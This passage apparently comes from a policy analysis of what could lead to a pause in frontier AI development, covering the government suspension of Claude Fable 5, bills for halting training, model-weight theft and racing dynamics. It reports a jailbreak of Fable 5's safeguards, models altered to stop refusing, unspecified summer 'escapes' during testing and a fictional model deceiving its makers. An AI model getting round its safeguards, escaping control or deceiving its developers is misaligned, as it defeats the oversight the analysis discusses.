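The attack's influence on the staff letter is less certain. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, and the letter's signatories made almost the same argument in July. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease that had several causes. More people probably signed the letter and paid attention to it because of the attack, but the idea behind it predated the attack.

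According to 80,000 Hours, the two events that did the most to build support for action in Congress were the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a public warning about AI. Coxon's resignation involved no security breach, which suggests that a credible insider can also make an abstract danger seem more urgent.

Other security scares led to different demands. After reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties called for tighter controls on chip exports, which would not slow American developers. In November, outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. These affected ordinary people far more than the July attack had, but the administration said they were unconnected, and nobody established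 that AI had caused them.

The incidents therefore helped put a power to halt AI on the agenda, but by early December Congress had not created one and Trump had not changed his position. Birkland found the same gap between attention and law after disasters in other fields.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

The US government forced two frontier models off the market before any of the summer's escapes became public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

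Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

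After two weeks of negotiations, the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

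The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. Under them, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company a letter that immediately requires it to get an export licence, without the usual public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

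The weakness in this legal theory is that customers who use Fable 5 never receive the model, only the answers that Anthropic's computers send back over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it said technology was not released merely because someone could access it. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the regulations exempt finished software from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the underlying code from it.

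A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. As a result, no court has yet clearly endorsed the legal theory.

The suspension is a precedent for quickly withdrawing a released model from customers. The government did not need a vote in Congress or a public finding of danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review because none was required. He said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, S&P Global (2026) reported. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the result is in effect a licensing regime that Congress never authorised.

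Commerce's order is a poor precedent for a pause in development. It restricted access to two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training others, and it applied to one company while its competitors carried on. A broader order could interfere with research, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals and a control on model weights would deny them access. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude the people needed to fix a security problem. But American staff could continue the work, so the order would disrupt and delay research rather than stop it.

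The case also suggests that governments don't always wait for a large, visible breach before acting. The strongest action any government is known to have taken against a frontier model in 2026 followed a private report of a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. The attack on Hugging Face a month later is not known to have led to a similar order against OpenAI. The government's relations with Anthropic may explain part of the difference, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court.

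### Who can stop what today

No federal law clearly allows the US government to stop an American company from training a model. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

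Officials who wanted to order a pause would have to adapt older laws. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identify the most promising ones, including export controls, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They think a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

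The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs. Its main powers of compulsion are suited to making a factory produce more steel, and are an awkward fit for ordering a company to stop work, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The extension in force earlier in 2026 also ran only until that September. The emergency powers act, which is the basis for American sanctions, covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Neither law is an obvious way to stop Americans from training a model on American computers.

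State laws address AI more explicitly but are weaker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report incidents and disclose how they manage risk, but neither gives officials a general power to halt training. Reports and audits could still contribute to a pause by revealing a danger, but someone else would have to act on it.

California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations for state safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups them with two federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, and warns that such plans leave the triggers undefined. None of the three is law. A state power to halt development would matter more in California than elsewhere because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Trump could not veto it, although the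 companies could challenge it in federal court.

The European Commission has the most explicit power to remove a frontier model from a market. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not stop a training run in California. A developer worried about losing European customers might pause anyway, though it could also keep training and sell to them later.

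China's government added AI safety to its national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan is for coordinating officials in a crisis and does not specify what would make a developer stop training. Regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service under rules from 2023, but those rules cover services offered to the public and exempt internal research. These written limits probably matter less in China than in the United States because the Chinese government has many informal ways to pressure companies, though it could stop only developers within its reach.

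The authorities with the clearest powers can stop access to a model, but the summer's escapes happened during testing and training, which only the developers can reliably stop at present.

### Proposals for a power to halt training

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would change this. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, itemises its five principles, which would work roughly as follows:

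1. A developer would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
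3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably get narrow exceptions.
5. An agency would set thresholds for capability and matching requirements for safety and security. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

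Amodei's preferred agency is CAISSI, the AI testing body in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September he also considered limiting how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, he now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train.

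That would be a large change from current law. If every leading model crossed a threshold at about the same time and no developer had good enough safeguards, the agency could block them all, which would create a general pause in the United States. Amodei says he opposes a pause, but his fifth principle would allow one in that case. He also wants a defined administrative process, which the Fable 5 order lacked.

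The waiting period would work differently, because a developer could go on training with its older models. How much it slowed research would depend on how often new models arrived. Suppose a company finishes a much more capable model every 180 days. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would have to do without their best model half the time:

90/180 = 50%

If new models arrived every 180 days, a hypothetical interval, a 60-day wait would take up a third of the time between them, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would take up about 8%. Each share would be larger if models arrived faster. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary wait is much milder than the law its chief executive wants.

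Three bills would also create some power to halt, or impose a halt directly. The table compares them with Amodei's plan.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would stop | When | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Large AI systems that companies offer to others | In an emergency, after consulting other agencies | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal government | Development, release or internal use of a model | If it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Covered |
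| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by passing it | Work on advanced AI, and superintelligence permanently | At once, until federal rules are in place | Covered |
| Amodei's principles | A qualified agency such as CAISSI | Training, internal use or release of a model | If its safeguards do not match its capability | Covered |

The Kill Switch Act has the narrowest reach. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in training would not meet that revenue threshold because it has earned nothing. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford that if it thought the model was worth more.

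The FRONTIER Act applies to training, but officials would need to show that a catastrophe was imminent. That would be hard, because evidence about a new model is often a worrying test result that experts interpret differently. A theft of weights might not qualify either, if nobody knew what the thief intended to do with them. The superintelligence bill avoids this problem by ordering the pause itself. Landes reports that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The largest models passed that figure in about 2023, so the pause would affect many models well behind the frontier.

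Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticizes lawmakers for not making clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. If the power is vague, officials may hesitate to use it in an emergency, or may use it against a company they dislike. The dispute over Fable 5 gives a concrete reason to worry about the second risk.

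Some critics doubt that Amodei's plan would stop much. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could give a dangerous company an official endorsement. Both criticisms appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports the testing requirement but worries that neither tests nor audits would effectively constrain developers.

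Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have backed was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his principles one of his top priorities and to leave states largely free to pass stricter rules. Observers will be able to judge how serious he was by the bills he supports in 2027.

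OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, but Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government in enforcing those limits.

### The votes in the new Congress

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Republicans had won 173 House seats by the latest count.

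A bill needs only a simple majority in the House, so Democrats could pass one alone. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. 80,000 Hours thinks this is probably achievable for an AI bill, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pushed for action.

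The president can then veto the bill. Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and he has rejected binding rules on AI. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Assuming that no Democrat defects, the number of Republicans needed would be:

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11, or 25% of the 44 Republicans

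House: 290 − 259 = 31, or about 18% of the 173 Republicans

The votes would be harder to find in the Senate. Each Democrat who voted no would mean one more Republican had to vote yes, so five Democratic defections would raise the number of Republicans needed to 16, more than a third of those in the Senate. Some Democrats might well vote against a halt, since it would hurt companies in their states and could make the stock market fall.

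Bills on related subjects can win large majorities. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how data centres get permits and protect customers from higher electricity costs. This is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a pause, because the vote was procedural and the bill was partly meant to help data centre construction.

80,000 Hours expects a veto override to be very difficult at the present level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules so much that they achieve little. It guesses that winning a supermajority, or changing Trump's mind, would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. This is close to the prediction that only a large incident would bring a general pause, except that the demonstration need not be a breach and could build on earlier events.

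Congress also has ways around a veto. It can attach measures to bills a president is reluctant to reject, such as the annual defence bill, and committees can make company staff testify under oath. Lawmakers could also choose a narrower measure with support in both parties. 80,000 Hours suggests a law requiring developers to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. Such a law could pause any developer with inadequate security, and its supporters could present it as protection against Chinese spies.

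Even an override would not guarantee a pause. The Department of Homeland Security and CAISSI both answer to the president, so if Congress gave either the power to stop training, Trump's appointees would decide whether to use it. Congress could write the pause into the law itself, as Sanders and Casar propose, but federal prosecutors would still have to enforce it.

The president's position also means that a pause could begin without Congress. In June, officials removed two models from the market with a single letter. If an incident convinced Trump that training itself was dangerous, his administration could pressure the companies the same day and leave the legal arguments until later. If he were not convinced, eleven Republican senators would have to change their minds for Congress to overrule him.

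## Stolen or leaked model weights as a trigger

People who expect a pause only after a large breach are usually thinking of the theft of a leading model's weights. No theft of a current frontier model has become public. But on 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had defences strong enough to stop skilled government hackers.

A theft could lead to a pause by alarming the public or, even if it were kept secret, by convincing a few officials that it was unsafe to train anything more powerful.

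### What a thief gains and still lacks

A developer spends heavily on computing, data and research, and the weights contain the result. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the price of training GPT-4, a thief with the weights could therefore have produced about 16 trillion tokens:

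$78,000,000 / $0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 16 trillion

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, and removing a model's trained refusals is easy. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests.

The most advanced models may now be worth stealing for what they have discovered. Daily Sabah reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a hostile government obtained those discoveries, it could in theory decrypt a lot of sensitive Western data.

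Stolen weights alone don't make the thief a frontier developer. Running one copy takes a few powerful servers, while running thousands of agents or training the model further takes a data centre full of advanced chips. American export controls make these chips hard for Chinese companies to buy.

The thief also lacks much of the know-how for building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief would struggle to take all of it at once but could easily take some, because a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways to steal such insights.

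Finally, a stolen copy gets no updates. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so someone who stole Mythos 5 would have had an outdated model within five months. A rival government could still use it to speed up its own AI research. A criminal gang might not care that the model is outdated, since it can still use an old model to break into a hospital that has not updated its software.

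### The RAND security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. Strong defences against one method do not make up for weak defences against another, because a thief needs only one that works. The researchers defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on which attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

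| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals who are not aiming at anyone in particular | Logging in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
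| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except those in use by customers |

The hardware limit in SL4 works because weights are such large files. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. A thief who could send out 10 megabytes a second would need a little over a day:

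10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 116 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others said it would not work and would interfere with legitimate use.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for reaching it by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead.

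### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times cited two unnamed people who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The exact rating is uncertain. Reuters could not verify the report. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company kept some security details private to avoid helping attackers. RAND could therefore have missed some of Anthropic's defences.

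However, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. Protection against insiders is part of SL3, so this is consistent with a rating just below that level. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level of security required.

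Better security would slow the companies down. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, check suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to the weights. These restrictions would most affect researchers who adjust and test models all day. A theft would therefore likely slow development somewhat, even if nobody ordered a pause.

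### Known thefts and the letters from Ro Khanna

At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and about their defences. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single theft, and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity.

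The letters, as reported, asked for information but not for a halt to training. The companies did not immediately comment, and no answers are public, though a Democratic House could demand them starting in January.

Alper notes few known cases of weight theft. 80,000 Hours considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, which would give it fuller access to some frontier models than the American government has. The suspicion is based on weak defences, and no public evidence confirms it.

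The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved technical files rather than model weights. American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Google noticed unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, and the case did not lead to a pause in AI development.

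### Copying a model without stealing its weights

People often confuse weight theft with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another by using that model's answers. Distillation needs only customer accounts. The imitator may learn how to solve certain programming problems, for example, but does not get the original model. The original model's developer can also cut off the imitator's access, which is impossible once a thief has a copy of the weights.

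In September 2026, American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies told developers to check customers' identities more carefully and to consider quietly sending suspicious customers to a weaker model.

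The US response to distillation is the closest available evidence of how the country reacts when a rival takes its AI capabilities. In April the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In November a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalties for illicit extraction, stronger defences and an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, which would mean developing more AI.

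OpenAI's response to suspected Chinese copying in 2025 was similar. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company installed fingerprint scanners, limited the number of employees who knew about sensitive projects and blocked unapproved internet connections.

Stealing weights would be more serious than distillation and might provoke a stronger response. But American officials would have the same complaint about both, that China is taking what American companies built, and so far that complaint has led to defences and threats of punishment.

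### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not get them all taken down. Within days, a programmer had adapted the software to run the smallest version on a laptop.

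That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta to explain how it had assessed the risk of a leak. The following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. The leak did not stop Meta from training models or make it more secretive.

Less than three weeks after LLaMA's weights leaked, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause. The letter was about the race to build models more powerful than GPT-4, which had just come out, and did not mention LLaMA.

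RAND counts the LLaMA leak as the only clear case of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. A model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024 may be a second. Neither leak caused a known disaster, and both companies already favoured sharing models openly. LLaMA was also far less capable than the models of 2026. Its leak is therefore good evidence that people can ignore the loss of a fairly harmless model, but weak evidence of how they would react to losing one as good at cyberattack as Mythos.

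### Grading three kinds of theft

MIRI's criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action help separate three cases: a state steals weights secretly, a theft becomes public while the thief keeps the weights, and somebody posts the weights for anyone to download. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does not grade any of these cases, so the grades below are rough judgements on its scale of pass, uncertain and fail. Like MIRI's own grades, they leave out whether a policy response is ready.

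| Criterion | Secret theft by a state | Theft that becomes public | Weights posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | Uncertain, because someone has to discover and reveal it | Uncertain, because most thieves would gain more by keeping the weights |
| Timely | Uncertain, because discovery could take years | Pass | Pass |
| Visceral | Fail | Fail | Uncertain, depending on what people do with the model |
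| Sudden | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Unexpected | Fail | Fail, after years of warnings | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | Fail | Uncertain, because people may simply blame hackers | Uncertain |
| Backlash | Fail | Fail, because most anger would be at the thief | Uncertain |

A publicly known theft of model weights would make headlines but wouldn't disrupt daily life. If the thief were Chinese, Americans would probably be angrier with China than with OpenAI, and that anger could easily increase support for faster development.

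Posting the weights online has the best chance of alarming people. Criminals anywhere could use the model immediately, and the first serious attack might come within days, while the leak was still in the news. The developer would also have to admit publicly that it could not get the model back.

Even so, people are used to downloadable models. CBS News reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer some, and that more than 70 companies signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to ban them. Hugging Face itself used such models to investigate the July attack, because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked some of its work. The Chinese company Moonshot says its downloadable Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. A leaked model would need to be clearly more dangerous than these to shock people as much as the July attack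 did.

The criteria may be too strict for a pause meant to improve security. MIRI is looking for an event that turns society against AI development, but a security pause doesn't require that hostility. A senator who wants the United States to build superintelligence first could still object to building it where China can steal it.

### If nobody knows about the theft

A theft of model weights cannot force a pause if neither the developer nor the government discovers it. Copying weights leaves the original file untouched, and SecurityWeek warns that someone could steal and misuse them "without anyone being aware". National security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public. Advanced attackers often remain in a system for years before anyone finds them.

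If investigators did find out, they might have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could reveal how they detected the thief or show other attackers that the developer was vulnerable. The California and New York laws described earlier do not require a report about stolen weights until somebody is hurt.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes it harder for the company to keep a theft of its model weights secret. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. But the attorney general can delay the disclosure to protect national security, and the theft of a frontier model by China would be an obvious case for doing so.

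Secrecy would prevent a public outcry but not necessarily a pause. Officials who learned of a theft in a classified briefing could press a developer to stop training the same day. In June, the Commerce Department acted on a private warning when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The developer might even describe the halt as routine maintenance, so outsiders would see a pause without knowing that an incident had forced it.

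A hidden theft might be enough to make one company pause, because only a few people would need to agree. That possibility counts against the prediction that only a visible breach would lead to a pause. A general pause would be much harder to arrange in secret, because it would involve rival companies and probably foreign governments, and they would want to know why they were stopping.

### What a theft might lead to instead

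A pause would not bring back stolen weights, and it could help the thief. A stolen model normally loses value as better ones appear, but if its developer pauses, the stolen copy stays close to the frontier for longer. Officials who care most about the American lead therefore have a serious argument against a pause, and several other responses to choose from.

The government could take over security. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that ordinary commercial security is not enough and that AI labs should be protected as strategic national assets. Arnold notes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Guards, vetting and isolated networks would slow research, but development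 would continue.

Government security is not reliably better. According to Khaleej Times, the New York Times reported on the day of the Financial Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI tools to break into several American agencies' networks, including ones used by the CIA and FBI. The agencies could still give AI companies useful intelligence about who was attacking them and how.

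The United States could also retaliate by imposing sanctions, restricting chip exports further or launching a cyberattack on the computers running the stolen model. These steps would let a president look tough without asking any American company to pause development. A cyberattack might also destroy the stolen model, though probably not every copy if the thief had made several.

The government could also urge developers to go faster and regain the lead. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the best model of an American company called OpenBrain. The American government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks against China's leading AI developer, but the attacks have little effect. OpenBrain keeps training and soon has a much better model.

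Later in the story, American officials do consider slowing down, because a leaked memo suggests that OpenBrain's newest model may be deceiving its makers. The earlier theft makes this decision harder, because China is now only a couple of months behind. The scenario is fiction and can't be evidence of what governments would do, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. A theft could make a later pause more difficult by shrinking the lead that would have allowed it.

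If somebody posted the weights online, sabotage and sanctions would do little because there would be too many copies. Developers might then rush their strongest models to hospitals, banks and software companies to help them find their own security flaws before criminals did. This would be sensible, but it would also make those institutions more dependent on frontier AI.

### The strongest case for a halt after a theft

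The best argument for stopping after a theft is that the attackers can probably steal the next model too if the developer has not fixed the weakness they used. They may even still be inside the network, where they could steal each more powerful model the developer trains.

Whether stopping would help the developer keep its lead depends on how likely a second theft is and how long the repairs take. Suppose the next model would put it six months ahead of the thief, and that without repairs there is an 80% chance of the thief stealing that model too. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, training at once gives an average lead of just over a month:

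0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months

Now suppose the developer first spends three months on security while the thief catches up by three months. Its next model would put it only three months ahead, but the repairs might cut the chance of theft to 10%:

0.9 × 3 = 2.7 months

The halt would then be worthwhile even for someone who cared only about staying ahead. But if the chance of a second theft without repairs were 50%, training immediately would give an average lead of 3 months, slightly longer than halting would. With these invented numbers, the halt gives a longer average lead only when that chance is above 55%. A known theft could raise an estimate of the chance to that level.

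The same reasoning favours a short halt. Repairs that take three months might be worth the wait, but a halt until SL5 could last until 2028 or 2029, which would give the thief plenty of time to overtake the developer. The developer would therefore probably fix the weakness that let the thief in, make other quick improvements, and resume training well below SL5.

This calculation leaves out any danger from the models themselves. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would see a longer halt as a benefit, and a theft would strengthen their case by showing that developers cannot keep control of their model weights. They could ally with people worried about China, at least for a few months, although the two groups would disagree about when to restart development.

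The weight-security law that 80,000 Hours suggests could appeal to both groups. It could also make a theft from one company lead to a pause for the whole American industry. If Congress required protection against government hackers, and Anthropic is right that no leading developer has it, all of them would have to stop until they had it. The RAND levels would give legislators a fairly clear condition for ending the pause, but inspectors would need access to company systems, which Anthropic says RAND did not have.

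A short halt of this kind might not require a known theft. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect its weights, although it denied that any incident was the cause. A theft would make the same decision easier for other developers to justify, and those that carried on would find it harder to explain why.

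## How competition between companies and countries delays a pause

A developer that pauses while its competitors carry on may lose its lead and its customers. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, each side does better by acting in its own interest whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A simple game with invented numbers shows how bad an incident would have to be before competitors stopped.

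### When each developer adds to the danger

Two developers each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 6. If both continue, each gets 4, because neither gains on the other and both have less time to make their models safe. If one continues alone, it gets 10 for taking the lead and the other gets 0.

Now suppose that each developer that continues also exposes both developers to an expected harm, h, the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. The table shows one developer's payoff.

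| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 6 | −h |
| Developer continues | 10 − h | 4 − 2h |

If the rival pauses, continuing is better as long as 10 − h is more than 6. If the rival continues, continuing is better as long as 4 − 2h is more than −h. Both conditions come down to the same thing:

h < 4

Suppose both developers put h at 1 before an incident and at 3 afterwards. If both continue, each now expects −2 instead of 2, while pausing together would give them 6. But a developer that stopped alone would get −3, so both continue even though the incident has changed their beliefs. This may explain why the heads of three leading companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and went on training larger models.

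If a worse incident raised h above 4, each developer would pause regardless of what the other did, so neither would need its rival to promise to do the same.

### When one developer could cause a disaster for everyone

Some dangers depend less on how many developers continue. A superintelligence that nobody could control might be a disaster for everyone even if only one developer built it. So suppose instead that the same harm, H, falls on both developers if either continues.

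| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 6 | −H |
| Developer continues | 10 − H | 4 − H |

If the harm, H, is above 4, a developer whose rival has paused does better by pausing too. But if the rival continues, the harm happens whether or not the developer pauses, so the developer does better by continuing, however large H is. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. If H is 5, two developers could be stuck racing for −1 each when pausing together would give them 6 each.

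Tan describes a similar 2025 result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND. They found that mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

To get from racing to pausing, each developer needs some assurance that the other will pause too. If it thinks there is a probability p of that, pausing is the better choice when:

p > 4/H

A developer would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would also pause if H were 5, but 20% would be enough if H were 20. A frightening incident can therefore help bring about a joint pause by reducing the trust developers need, and inspections or a treaty can help by increasing the trust they have.

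An incident could also make a joint pause less likely by reducing trust between countries. If China stole an American model, American officials might take the dangers of AI more seriously but be less willing to believe that China would keep to a pause.

### A model in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan is more pessimistic. In his mathematical model, even a huge disaster doesn't slow the race once it has begun. Two competitors are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities at every kind of mental work. The first to deploy it, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the other competitor, the follower, gets a share S of that value. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

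Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

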